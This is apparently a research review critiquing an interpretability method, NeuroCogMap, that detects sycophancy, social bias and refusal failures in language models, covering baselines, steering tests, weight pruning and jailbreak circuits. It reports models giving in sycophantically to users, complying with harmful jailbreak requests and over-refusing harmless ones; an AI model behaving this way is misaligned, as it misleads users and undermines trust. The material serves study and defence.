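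Detection weakened when the training and test responses came from different model families. The average AUROC of RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the classifier, fell from 0.667 within a family to 0.595 across families. Training on several families at once gave much better results on unseen models. Simple pooling reached 0.850 on an open-source family left out of training, and 0.782 on GPT models after training only on open-source ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to pooling, but these scores are higher than most within-family scores, so differences between the test sets may explain part of it.

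On Gemma responses, RoBERTa-large scored 0.694, which is similar to NeuroCogMap's results on Gemma2-2B. These figures can't be used to rank the two methods because the studies set different tasks. Jiang and colleagues test reversed opinions on everyday choices, while Sun and colleagues test factual answers and reviews. The studies also use different responses, labelling rules and train-test splits. NeuroCogMap's features come from the model's internal activity after it has processed the user's cue, whereas RoBERTa-large never receives the cue. Still, the stance-reversal study shows that a text classifier can reach about 0.7 on a related task, so the lack of one among Sun and colleagues' baselines is a serious gap.

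Internal access may help with some models but not others. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with text baselines on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The probes were 15.2% more accurate on Llama-8B, but the text baselines were 8.7% more accurate on Falcon-H1R. The paper interprets the Llama result as an internal shift that the text doesn't show, though a stronger text classifier might have found it.

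With reasoning models, the missing side of the comparison sometimes appears in the text. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning at the points where models gave in to the user. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model, the reasoning still contained the correct position. A monitor with access to both the reasoning and the answer could look for a contradiction between them, but many companies don't show users the full reasoning.

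### Whether sycophancy is one behaviour inside the model

Answer and Feedback both count as sycophancy, but they may not involve the same internal activity. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two kinds of conversation. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant starts neutral and then endorses the user's view.

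GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange, and the model under study wrote the reply to the pushback. GPT-5 then labelled the conversations and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100. For each model and each kind of sycophancy, the researchers collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of similar average length. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the conversation and tested each probe on both kinds of sycophancy.

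| Training data → test data | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind works almost as well on the other, but in Llama it loses much of its performance. The difference-in-means directions for the two kinds are also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) and nearly unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds in much the same way and that Llama represents them more separately, though they acknowledge that remaining differences between the datasets could affect the results. Two models are also too few to show which pattern is more common.

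These AUROCs are far above NeuroCogMap's, probably because the conversation contains both sides of the comparison. The assistant's original position is in the text, so a reader can see whether the reply abandons it. However, GPT-5-mini wrote that position, so the test shows whether a model drops a view attributed to it rather than one it would have expressed itself. The probes may also be detecting agreement in general rather than sycophancy. Ruling this out would require conversations in which the user is right and the assistant agrees for a good reason. Baez and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) that found separate internal directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement, so the distinction may be detectable.

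A single detector can work for both kinds even when the model represents them differently. In Llama, a linear probe trained on both scored 0.92 on each, matching or slightly outperforming the specialised probes. But a detector trained on only one kind could fail badly on the other. Sun and colleagues fitted and tested their detector separately for each setting, and they based their account of weakened independent judgement on the Feedback setting. Training the detector on Feedback and testing it on Answer without refitting would show whether that account applies to both settings.

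## Social bias: when every detector scores near the ceiling

NeuroCogMap's detector never reached an AUROC of 0.7 on sycophancy, but on social bias the same design ranked almost every case correctly, and so did a plain hidden-state probe. Much of the difference between the two behaviours' scores probably comes from the test questions and their labels.

### One question from BBQ

The test questions come from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*, 2021). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes one item in which a 72-year-old at a concert hall grabs a seat in the back while their grandson asks for one in the front. The question is "Who was hearing impaired?" A BBQ question has three possible answers, which here would be the 72-year-old, the grandson, and a phrase such as "cannot be determined". The story gives no information about anyone's hearing, so the third answer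 is correct. Choosing the 72-year-old matches a stereotype about age.

Each BBQ template is handwritten around a documented stereotype and has two slots for the people or groups involved. It also has two questions, and the second one here might ask who had good hearing. An additional passage settles the answer, turning the ambiguous context into an informative one. If that passage mentioned the grandson's hearing aids, the correct answer to the first question would be "the grandson" rather than "cannot be determined".

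### A biased answer and a biased model

A model that answers "the 72-year-old" has no evidence for its choice, but one answer doesn't show why it made that choice. It may have relied on the stereotype, guessed, or favoured the person mentioned first. Researchers separate these possibilities by counting answers over many questions. The BBQ bias score, as *MASCRDM* (2026) describes it, starts from the share $r$ of answers naming a group that match the stereotype. For ambiguous contexts, it also takes into account how often the model fails to choose the "unknown" option:

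$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})(2r - 1)$$

The score is 0 when half of the answers naming a group match the stereotype. Researchers often multiply it by 100, which gives the range from −100 to +100 in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). The table shows two made-up models that each answer 1,000 ambiguous questions.

| Model | "Cannot be determined" | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | $s_{\text{amb}}$ |
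|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 600 | 350 | 50 | 0.30 |

A perfect response-level detector would flag 200 of A's answers and 350 of B's. From the flags alone, both models would look biased, even though A goes against the stereotype as often as it follows it. A response-level detector can find an unsupported answer that matches a stereotype, but finding a tendency also requires counting the unsupported answers that go against it.

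*BharatBBQ* (2025), a version of the benchmark for India, uses the second question in each template to distinguish stereotyping from a habit of naming the same group whatever the question. A model with that habit might answer "the 72-year-old" both when asked who was hearing impaired and when asked who had good hearing. Only the first answer would count as biased, even though the same habit produced both.

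### The near-tie with a plain probe

Sun and colleagues used four BBQ categories: age (1,840 items), disability (778), gender identity (2,836) and nationality (1,540). The table gives the mean AUROC across the four categories.

| Detector | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Perplexity | 0.883 | 0.733 |
| Attention to group names | 0.534 | 0.569 |

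Sun and colleagues conclude that the parcel-level account captures biased answers better than measures of surprise or attention do. The scores support this, but the comparison with the probe matters more. On Gemma2-9B-IT, NeuroCogMap's detector beats perplexity by 0.259, and the probe beats it by 0.258. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one biased and one fair answer, NeuroCogMap's detector would put about 8 in the wrong order, the probe about 9 and perplexity about 267. Access to hidden states is therefore enough to achieve nearly all of the gain, and the account of mechanism adds almost nothing.

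This is a ceiling effect. The test is so easy that good detectors all score close to the maximum, so their scores can't be used to rank them. On Gemma2-2B, no detector could have beaten the probe by more than about 0.001, even if it was based on an accurate account of bias. The near-tie therefore neither supports nor refutes Sun and colleagues' account. On Llama-3.1-8B, their detector scored 1.00 in all four categories. They left social bias out of that model's chart of detection results because the methods' scores could differ so little.

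NeuroCogMap's detector has one advantage over the probe, which is that its final classifier has only 12 inputs, while a probe that joins two full hidden states of Gemma2-2B has 4,608. A person can inspect 12 inputs more easily, and a smaller classifier might need fewer labelled examples. Training both detectors on a few dozen answers could test whether it needs fewer, and might also lower the scores enough to show a difference between the detectors.

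The two weaker baselines leave out useful information. The perplexity baseline uses the same four features as the Answer version for sycophancy, but replaces the correct and suggested answers with the two group answers, so these features don't show which of the two the model favours. They also omit the likelihood of the "unknown" option. The baseline still reaches 0.883 on Gemma2-2B, perhaps because the model's own answer has a different perplexity when it is a stock phrase than when it is a name copied from the story.

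The attention baseline averages how much the answer attends to each group's name. Sun and colleagues base it on *Bias A-head?*, an earlier study of individual attention heads. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) summarises that study as finding that a small subset of heads contributes disproportionately to biased associations. The baseline has no separate features for individual heads, so averaging could hide the signal from that subset.

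### Reading the label from the answer

Sun and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to label the tested model's answers according to which option they expressed. For each answer, GPT-OSS-20B received the story, the question, the options, the answer itself and a note of which option matched the stereotype. Sun and colleagues instructed it to label answers that expressed uncertainty as unbiased. It was to match any other answer to the closest option, then label the answer biased if that option was the stereotyped one and "antibias" if not. The detection tests count "antibias" answers as fair.

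These instructions suit only ambiguous contexts, because in an informative context the stereotyped option may be correct. Sun and colleagues appear to have left out informative contexts, though they don't say so outright. They describe the items as underdetermined, and their item counts for the four categories are exactly half those in the public dataset, where half of the items have ambiguous contexts.

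With labels like these, the obvious text baseline is a string match that flags every answer without a phrase such as "cannot be determined" or "not known". BBQ's developers used ten equivalent phrases for this option, so a short list should recognise most such answers. If the list worked perfectly, it would catch every biased answer, and its only false alarms would be answers that name the other group. Let $u$ be the share of fair answers that express uncertainty. Then

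$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + u}{2}$$

If 98% of the fair answers expressed uncertainty, the string match would score 0.99, about the same as the two internal detectors on Gemma2-9B-IT. If only half did, it would score 0.75.

The string match could tie with the internal detectors or fall well short of them. Without any intervention, 58.3% of Gemma2-2B's answers were fair, below the 66.7% expected from choosing among the three options at random. The model may often name the other group, which would make the string match perform worse. For Gemma2-9B-IT, between 80.8% and 89.6% of answers were fair, depending on the category, and most of those probably expressed uncertainty. A tie would suggest that the internal detectors mainly detect when the model declines to choose. If the string match fell well short, the next baseline to try would be a text classifier that receives the story, question, options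 and answer.

As with refusal failure, wording could also explain the parcel results. In the disability category, "Medical Disease Knowledge" and "Demographic Comparison" were more active during biased answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model treated a person's disability as evidence about them. But a biased answer often has to name the person with the disability, while "cannot be determined" names nobody, and naming the person could by itself activate these parcels. The largest difference was in "Duality Coordination", which was more active during fair answers. Sun and colleagues describe this parcel as responding to words such as "both", "and" and "or".

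In Sun and colleagues' human check, annotators applied the bias categories consistently, but their majority label matched the automatic one on only 77 of 120 answers, even with just two classes. Most disagreements were over answers automatically labelled "antibias", which the annotators often considered biased. The annotators' view is reasonable, since the story gives no more reason to name the grandson than the 72-year-old. The researchers describe the bias labels as more sensitive to the scoring rules than their other labels.

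Random labelling errors would have kept every detector well below 1.000, because the detectors could not have predicted them from the model's activity. The near-perfect scores suggest that the disputed labels follow a pattern the detectors can learn. If the 120 answers were typical, a detector that matched the automatic labels perfectly would still disagree with people on about a third of the answers.

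### Harder tests

Researchers could make the existing test harder by removing the answers that express uncertainty and having the detector separate stereotyped answers from opposite ones. Both kinds of answer name a group, so the string match would score 0.5. Including both questions from each template would also stop a detector from relying on the name, because "the 72-year-old" would be stereotyped for one question but not the other. Sun and colleagues also shuffled individual items into the five folds, so near-copies from one template could appear in both training and test data.

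Another option is to change the wording of the answers. A detector could be trained on some of the ten "unknown" phrases and tested on the rest, or the model could answer with a letter while the order of the options varies. The answer's text would then no longer reveal its type, but a probe might still recover the type from the model's hidden states. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained small non-linear probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether it would choose the stereotyped, opposite or "unknown" answer. Most of the probes' predictions closely matched the model's choices, even in layers where attention showed little sign of bias. Passing the letter test would therefore show that a detector can predict the model's choice, but not that it has found the cause of that choice.

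Informative contexts are harder because the same words can be right in one story and wrong in another. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which proposes ways to reduce bias, reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of context. A method that pushes a model towards "unknown" would score well on ambiguous questions and fail on informative ones. The string match would also fail on informative ones, because it would flag every correct answer that names a person. To do well on both, a detector must consider whether the story supports the answer.

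A demographic swap exchanges the groups and keeps the rest of the story the same. In the concert-hall example, the grandson would take the seat in the back and the 72-year-old would ask for one in the front. A model that names the 72-year-old in both versions is choosing by age. If it instead names whoever sits in the back, it is choosing by seat, but the current labels would still count one of its two answers as biased. A stricter label would count an answer as biased only if the model picks the same group after the swap. As with sycophancy, this requires a second run of the model.

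### Free text and attention heads

Most uses of a language model don't involve choosing from three answers. If a manager asks for a reference letter for a nurse, the model might praise her warmth but hardly mention her skill. The letter may be reasonable by itself, but it is evidence of bias if letters about men with the same record consistently emphasise skill.

*Semantic and Structural Analysis of Implicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a swap test for this kind of output. It changes only a social attribute in the prompt and converts each output $i$ into a vector $v_i$ that represents its meaning. It then adds up how far the squared distances between paired outputs exceed a margin $m$:

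$$L = \sum_{(i,j)} \big[\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 - m\big]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into 0, so differences smaller than the margin don't count. The margin is needed because even two letters from the same prompt will differ. Sampling several letters per prompt would show how much variation to expect without a swap. Some larger differences are appropriate, as when a model gives different exercise advice to people aged 24 and 72. The method scores pairs of outputs, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to flagging a single letter.

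Research on attention heads mostly aims to find where bias arises in a model rather than whether a particular response is biased. In *Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis*, Varadarajan and Songdechakraiwut (2025) used StereoSet, another collection of stereotypes, and found that biases about categories such as gender and profession were concentrated in certain heads of GPT-2, an older model.

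*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such findings. It compares a method that ranks heads using fair and unfair responses with a ranking based on response length alone. The two sets of head scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.950 on a Qwen model and −0.768 on a Llama model), so the original data couldn't separate bias from length.

Those data contained no long unfair responses or short fair ones, so the researchers asked the models for both brief and verbose responses. Within a single prompt, the selected heads did not track length. This is evidence against the heads simply measuring length, but it doesn't establish that they measure bias. The effect of switching heads off was also hard to measure, because the scoring counted damaged text as fair. In one test, unfairness appeared to fall by 0.127, but 31% of the output was impossible to classify.

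## Whether a better detection score is evidence of a mechanism

On social bias, a plain probe with no account of mechanism did as well as NeuroCogMap's detector. Sun and colleagues nevertheless treat their detection scores as support for an explanation. They conclude that uncertainty, superficial mistakes and general differences in hidden states can't account for every failure, and that some failures can arise from breakdowns in distinct internal systems. Set out step by step, the argument is:

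1. A detector built from named internal systems scores higher than the baselines.
2. The baselines cover the rival explanations.
3. The names describe what the systems do.
4. So the failure is a breakdown in those systems.

The scores mostly support the first step. Apart from the near-tie with the probe, the main exception is sycophancy in the Answer setting on Llama-3.1-8B, where attention to the user's opinion had an AUROC of 0.675, compared with 0.642 for NeuroCogMap's detector. The other steps are much less certain.

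### Rival explanations

A high score favours one explanation over another only if it would be less likely under the other. Let $E$ be the score, $M$ the account of mechanism and $R$ a rival, such as the wording of the answers:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Suppose these are the only two candidates and they are equally likely at first. If a high score has a probability of 90% under $M$ and 80% under $R$, observing it raises the probability of $M$ only from 50% to 53%. If the probability under $R$ is instead 10%, the same score raises the probability of $M$ to 90%. A good baseline helps show which case applies. For example, if a strong text classifier did badly on the same responses, wording would be a much less likely explanation for NeuroCogMap's score.

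Sun and colleagues didn't run that test, but someone defending their method could answer that no list of baselines is complete. Their detector's final classifier also takes only 12 numbers as input, so it has less room to fit accidental patterns than a probe with thousands of inputs.

Both points are fair, but a text classifier was an obvious baseline to include. The detector could also be picking up wording even though its input is only 12 numbers. In each round of training, a fixed rule selects the parcels, and the links between them, that differ most between failures and normal responses. If the words of the answer cause those differences, the 12 numbers are a summary of the words.

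### What the names add

The selection rule does not use the parcels' names. Six of the 12 inputs would be the same if someone shuffled names such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Concrete Action Processing" among the parcels. The other six describe broader capabilities, such as safety or verification, each of which combines many parcels. Names could affect these six, because half of the score linking a parcel to a capability comes from the similarity of their written descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions and rebuilding the detector would show how much they contribute. If the AUROC stayed the same, it would be no evidence that the names are right.

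Sun and colleagues offer separate evidence for the names. They used each parcel's description to predict how active it would be on new examples, then compared the predictions with its real activity. The correlation was 0.21 on Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative. The descriptions predict some of the variation in activity but leave most of it unexplained.

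In another test, boosting a single parcel moved the model's output towards that parcel's description. However, the scoring was generous, because the researchers left out examples whose text didn't change and, when they tried several strengths, kept the best score for each example.

Even an accurate description of a parcel may identify a topic rather than a function. A parcel that responds to text about law and morality may not be evaluating anything. Researchers could test this by comparing its response to a neutral history of a banned substance with its response to a harmful request that contains no legal or moral vocabulary. The parcel should respond more to the history if it tracks the topic, and more to the harmful request if it evaluates requests.

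Naming the parcels also makes it easy to find an explanation that fits almost any result. The parcels named "Uncertainty Clarification Module" and "Logical Reasoning Core" were more active during sycophantic feedback, and Sun and colleagues infer that the model's reasoning remained available while its independent judgement weakened. The result would have fitted that account at least as well if those parcels had been more active during independent responses. For social bias, they describe a circuit for comparison and uncertainty in fair answers, but one of its strongest links joins "Spatial Direction Processing" to "Locative Retrieval Module", whose names refer to space.

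Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. Researchers could give people only the parcels' names, ask them which parcels should be more active during sycophancy, and check whether their choices are more accurate than chance.

### Cause or record

The main difficulty is that all the activity Sun and colleagues measure comes after the model has chosen its first token, a choice that often settles whether it refuses. They average each parcel's activity over the tokens of the answer, but the model computes the hidden state at a token only after choosing that token. It chooses the first token from the state at the end of the prompt, which the average leaves out.

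The detector could score 0.99 whether a control system had failed or the model had complied for an unrelated reason, because it would be detecting an answer the model had already begun.

The best reply is that activity during the answer helps produce the rest of it, because a model writes one token at a time and the state at each token helps determine the next. A parcel that responds to "I can't" may also keep the refusal going, and a model that starts to comply can still stop. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the model began to refuse or comply, which a breakdown of control is supposed to explain.

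Sun and colleagues test whether a feature in one layer could influence a feature in a later layer by comparing the direction the first adds to the hidden state with the direction the second responds to. A close match shows that the earlier feature could affect the later one, but not that this effect mattered in a particular answer.

A more direct test would measure the parcels at the last token of the prompt. By default, the researchers had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so the prompt alone determined the answer. A detector that worked at that point couldn't be relying on the text of the answer, because the model wouldn't have written it yet. It could still be detecting the topic, since a model may refuse requests about weapons more reliably than requests about fraud. Comparing several wordings of the same request, some refused and some not, would reduce that problem.

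### Five claims that need different evidence

"These parcels are behind the behaviour" can mean several things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Prediction: the parcels' activity predicts the behaviour | High scores on new cases |
| Localisation: the information is mainly in these parcels | A clear drop in score when the same detector uses an equal number of other parcels |
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on them | Removing them stops the behaviour, while removing an equal number of others does not |
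| Sufficiency: they can produce the behaviour | Activating them produces it in cases where it would not otherwise occur |
| Specificity: they matter mainly for this behaviour | Changing them affects this behaviour much more than others |

A detection score is direct evidence only of how well the detector predicts failures. To call a failure a breakdown in particular systems, researchers also need evidence of cause, which they get by changing the parcels and observing what the model does. Researchers who study circuits often use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which they switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives.

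### NeuroCogMap's steering tests

Sun and colleagues did change them. While the model wrote, they boosted up to three parcels that had been more active in normal responses and suppressed up to three that had been more active in failures. At each layer, they changed the hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \sum_p \alpha_p v_p, \qquad \alpha_p = 0.3 \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_p}{80}\right)$$

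Here $v_p$ is the combined direction of the parcel's features at that layer, and $\Delta_p$ is the parcel's average activity in normal responses minus its average in failures. The researchers chose the overall strength $\eta$ using separate validation data. The table shows each result before and after steering, in percent. The researchers plot the refusal results for Gemma2-9B-IT but don't give the numbers.

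| Measure | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal accuracy, AdvBench | 38.3 → 98.6 | – | 72.4 → 79.8 |
| Fair answers, BBQ age | 58.3 → 90.1 | 80.8 → 81.6 | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| Fair answers, BBQ disability | 56.2 → 88.8 | 88.4 → 84.8 | 50.1 → 54.3 |
| Fair answers, BBQ gender identity | 58.2 → 93.7 | 88.9 → 88.5 | 70.6 → 72.8 |
| Fair answers, BBQ nationality | 60.4 → 65.6 | 89.6 → 91.6 | 71.5 → 71.6 |
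| Sycophancy rate, Answer | 28.4 → 26.4 | 20.2 → 18.0 | 26.4 → 25.3 |
| Sycophancy rate, Feedback | 59.1 → 57.3 | 63.2 → 60.9 | 64.4 → 61.9 |

The best evidence for the account is that changing these parcels changed Gemma2-2B's behaviour, which no detection score could show. Steering cut refusal failures on AdvBench from 61.7% to 1.4% and raised the mean share of fair answers on BBQ from 58.3% to 84.5%.

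These tests did not control for the choice of parcels. Sun and colleagues compared steered output only with unsteered output, and report no run with random or unrelated parcels steered at the same strength. If steering random parcels had raised refusal accuracy to 90%, only 8.6 points of the gain would depend on picking the right ones. The researchers could clearly have run this control, because they used unrelated parcels as a comparison when they tested which parcels support which capabilities.

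A model can also score well on these measures by behaving indiscriminately. One that refuses everything scores 100% on AdvBench, and one that always says "cannot be determined" scores 100% on ambiguous BBQ questions. Garbled text might count as a success too, since it contains neither harmful help nor a stereotyped choice. To rule this out, researchers would have to apply the same steering to harmless requests and to BBQ questions whose stories settle the answer.

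Boosting some parcels while suppressing others makes the result harder to interpret. If suppression alone stopped the failures, the suppressed parcels would look necessary for them. If the boost alone stopped them, the failures might not depend on the suppressed parcels. For example, pushing a model's hidden states towards those typical of a refusal could make it refuse regardless of why it had complied.

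Steering improved the bias results on Gemma2-9B-IT in two categories and worsened them in two. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works best when the model has plenty of bias left to remove. That may explain the 9B model, but it doesn't explain why fair answers about nationality rose by only 5.2 points on Gemma2-2B, where they started at 60.4%, or why the changes on Llama-3.1-8B were small. On Llama, the detector had an AUROC of 1.00 in all four categories, yet steering raised the mean share of fair answers only from 65.4% to 66.9%. Parcels that detect biased answers perfectly may therefore give little control over them.

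Sycophancy fell slightly in all six tests. If the tests were independent and each rate was equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall about once in 64 times. The effect is probably real, but on Gemma2-2B at least 93% of the sycophancy remained in both settings. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a weakening of independent judgement that is spread widely through the model.

The steering formula suggests a simpler reason for the small effect. On Gemma2-2B, "Legal-Moral Evaluation" had a $\Delta_p$ of 105.48 for refusal, which gives a coefficient of 0.26. The largest difference reported for independent feedback was 13.98, which gives 0.05. With the same $\eta$, the push against sycophancy was therefore about a fifth as strong as the one for refusal. A stronger push might have worked better, so the small effect is weak evidence for or against the account.

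### Removing weights and circuits

Independent studies have tested causes without using parcels. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights that help models write harmful responses. They estimated each weight's contribution, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

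Removing the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified sharply reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen models. Removing weights identified from one type of harm also reduced others. For example, removing those identified from malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They therefore conclude that different kinds of harmful response share part of their mechanism.

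The researchers also ran the controls that NeuroCogMap's steering tests lack. Removing a similarly sized random set of weights did not have the same effect, and neither did removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. They couldn't use the method to remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities, so it doesn't isolate every capability it targets. Scores on 17 general benchmarks stayed largely intact, although instruction following suffered most and the models refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Refusing more often doesn't explain the whole effect, because harmful responses also fell sharply when the researchers prevented the models from refusing.

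Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for harmful behaviour, but not that they are sufficient. Zeroing all the other weights makes the model collapse, because writing a harmful answer also requires ordinary language skills. The claim of necessity is also limited, because training the models on harmful examples after the selected weights were pruned largely restored the behaviour.

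Some of their findings fit NeuroCogMap's account of refusal failure. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so a model's understanding of harm can be separate from its ability to act on that understanding. But these findings are not evidence that the parcels are the right units or are named correctly.

The pruning results also suggest that "breakdown" may be the wrong word for these failures. Harmful generation was much easier to separate from ordinary skills in models with safety training than in their base versions. Sun and colleagues based their account of refusal failure on Gemma2-2B, a base model that complied with most AdvBench requests and may never have had a reliable control system to break down.

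Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for circuits that lead Llama-2-7B-chat to agree to jailbreak prompts. Switching these circuits off while the model chose its first token reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 80%. This happens before the model has written anything, so the circuits can't merely reflect an answer it has already given. But they might also help the model agree to harmless requests, so showing that they are specific to jailbreaks would require testing harmless requests too. The 80% figure measures prevention, and using the circuits for detection would also require showing that their activity separates successful attacks from other prompts.

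### Consistent or specific

A circuit can pass a test of necessity and still be a poor explanation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They measured necessity by comparing removal of the circuit with removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

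If an intact model scores 80%, and its accuracy falls to 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is the 40-point difference between those two results divided by 80, or 0.5. Subtracting the effect of a random set in the same way would separate the effect of choosing particular parcels from the effect of steering in general.

They then asked whether a task uses the same parts from one example to the next, and whether removing its circuit does more damage than removing circuits for other tasks. The specificity gap is the difference in damage, in percentage points of accuracy. These are the results from one of their two methods for finding circuits:

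| Parts of the circuit | Median share of an example's circuit found in at least half of the examples | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |

MLP blocks are the parts of a layer that transform each token's vector separately, and neurons are the individual units inside them. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent between examples, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied greatly between examples.

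The method for finding circuits also affected the result. For whole heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56.

Li and Subramani repeated the work on Gemma-2-2B with SAE features from Gemma Scope, the collection that Sun and colleagues used for the same model. Circuits made of these features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and only slightly more consistent. The tasks did not include harmful behaviour, so the figures may not apply to it. A defender of NeuroCogMap could argue that parcels solve the consistency problem, because a group of similar features may be active in many examples even when no single feature is.

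Grouping could also make the parcels less specific to one behaviour. "Legal-Moral Evaluation" was more active in refusals of harmful requests and in independent feedback, and "Social Norm Reasoning" was more active in independent feedback and in fair answers on BBQ. Researchers could measure this by steering each behaviour with the parcels chosen for the others. If the parcels chosen for refusal reduced sycophancy and bias as much as the parcels chosen for those behaviours, they would be general controls on how the model answers, and there would be much less support for explaining each failure separately.

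## What a comparison has to hold equal

Steering and pruning can test whether parts of a model cause a failure. Comparing detection scores tests only whether one kind of evidence predicts failures better than another, and the two detectors must differ only in the evidence they use. Otherwise, one may score higher because it had a longer stretch of text, more labelled examples, more tuning, more compute or a test that favoured it.

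Sun and colleagues control for some of these differences. They give every detector the same labels and folds, and they select parcels, standardise features and fit the classifier on the training folds alone. This is sound because selecting parcels on the whole dataset would let the test labels influence the detector. They also fixed the selection rule and the type of classifier for every behaviour, so they could not pick a different version for each dataset. The detectors still differ in access and supervision.

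### Five sources of a false winner

A fair comparison gives each detector the same span of text as well as access to the same parts of the model. In the refusal tests, the first-token baseline uses only the first few positions, so it can miss answers that open with a warning and then comply, whereas NeuroCogMap's detector uses the whole answer. Running a hidden-state detector on the first few tokens and a likelihood detector on the whole answer would separate the effect of the text span from the effect of using hidden states instead of likelihoods.

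Extra labelled data can change which method performs better. The probes in McKenzie and colleagues' study initially ranked the cases less well than a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but overtook it once labelled examples from the same sources as the test conversations were added to their training. The prompted model received no labels, so this result reflects the extra labels as well as the evidence each method used. McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuned monitors give a fairer comparison with the original probes, because both learned from the same synthetic data.

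Unequal tuning favours the detector that researchers tuned most. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) addresses the underlying problem, which is that the best setting's error looks too low when the same folds are used both to choose the setting and to measure its error. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.74 on average. An equally good baseline that the researchers tried only once would appear about 0.04 worse. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this by using development data to choose among six ways of combining tokens, and they kept their choice even though another option did slightly better on the test sets.

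Compute matters because some internal methods need a lot of it. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sun and colleagues use an SAE with 32,768 features at each of 32 layers. Computing all of them takes about 8.6 billion operations per token, which is over half of what the model itself needs and about a million times what a linear probe needs. A judge with about 4 billion parameters would use the same amount of compute. Computing only the features that belong to parcels would take less, but a judge matched for compute would still be a fairer baseline than a perplexity score, which takes almost no extra compute.

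Finally, both detectors have to score the same cases. A test full of gibberish suffixes favours perplexity, and one full of fluent role-play favours a judge. Missing verdicts can also distort the result. McKenzie and colleagues found that language models often refused to classify the test conversations. Dropping those cases would have changed the test only for the language models, so the researchers gave each model two ready-made verdicts and compared how likely it was to produce each one.

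### Fitting the likelihood features

Sun and colleagues use single scores, such as self-consistency and the perplexity baseline for refusal failure, without any training. Their own detector learns from labels how to weigh 12 numbers. (For sycophancy and social bias, "perplexity" is a set of four numbers with a trained classifier, so this objection doesn't apply there.)

Training at least lets a detector learn whether high or low scores indicate the harmful behaviour. In the Feedback setting on Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.402, which means that sycophantic responses tended to come from more consistent sets of samples, the opposite of what the baseline assumes. Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.598. NeuroCogMap's detector scored 0.660, so its lead would shrink from 0.258 to 0.062. A classifier trained on the same labels would probably have found the right direction.

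Fitting logistic regression to a single score can do little more for AUROC than choose whether high or low values indicate harm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the cases. Logistic regression helps more when it combines several features. Suppose stock refusals have low perplexity, harmful answers medium, and a base model's rambling refusals high. No single threshold separates the harmful answers, but a classifier given perplexity and its square can pick out the middle range.

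The remedy is to give the same logistic regression a set of likelihood features. For refusal failure, a reasonable set of 12 would be:

- the perplexity of the prompt and of the response, as separate features
- the mean, maximum and spread of surprise over the response
- the same three summaries of entropy
- the average surprise of the first five tokens and of the last five
- the change in surprise from the first half of the response to the second
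- the number of tokens

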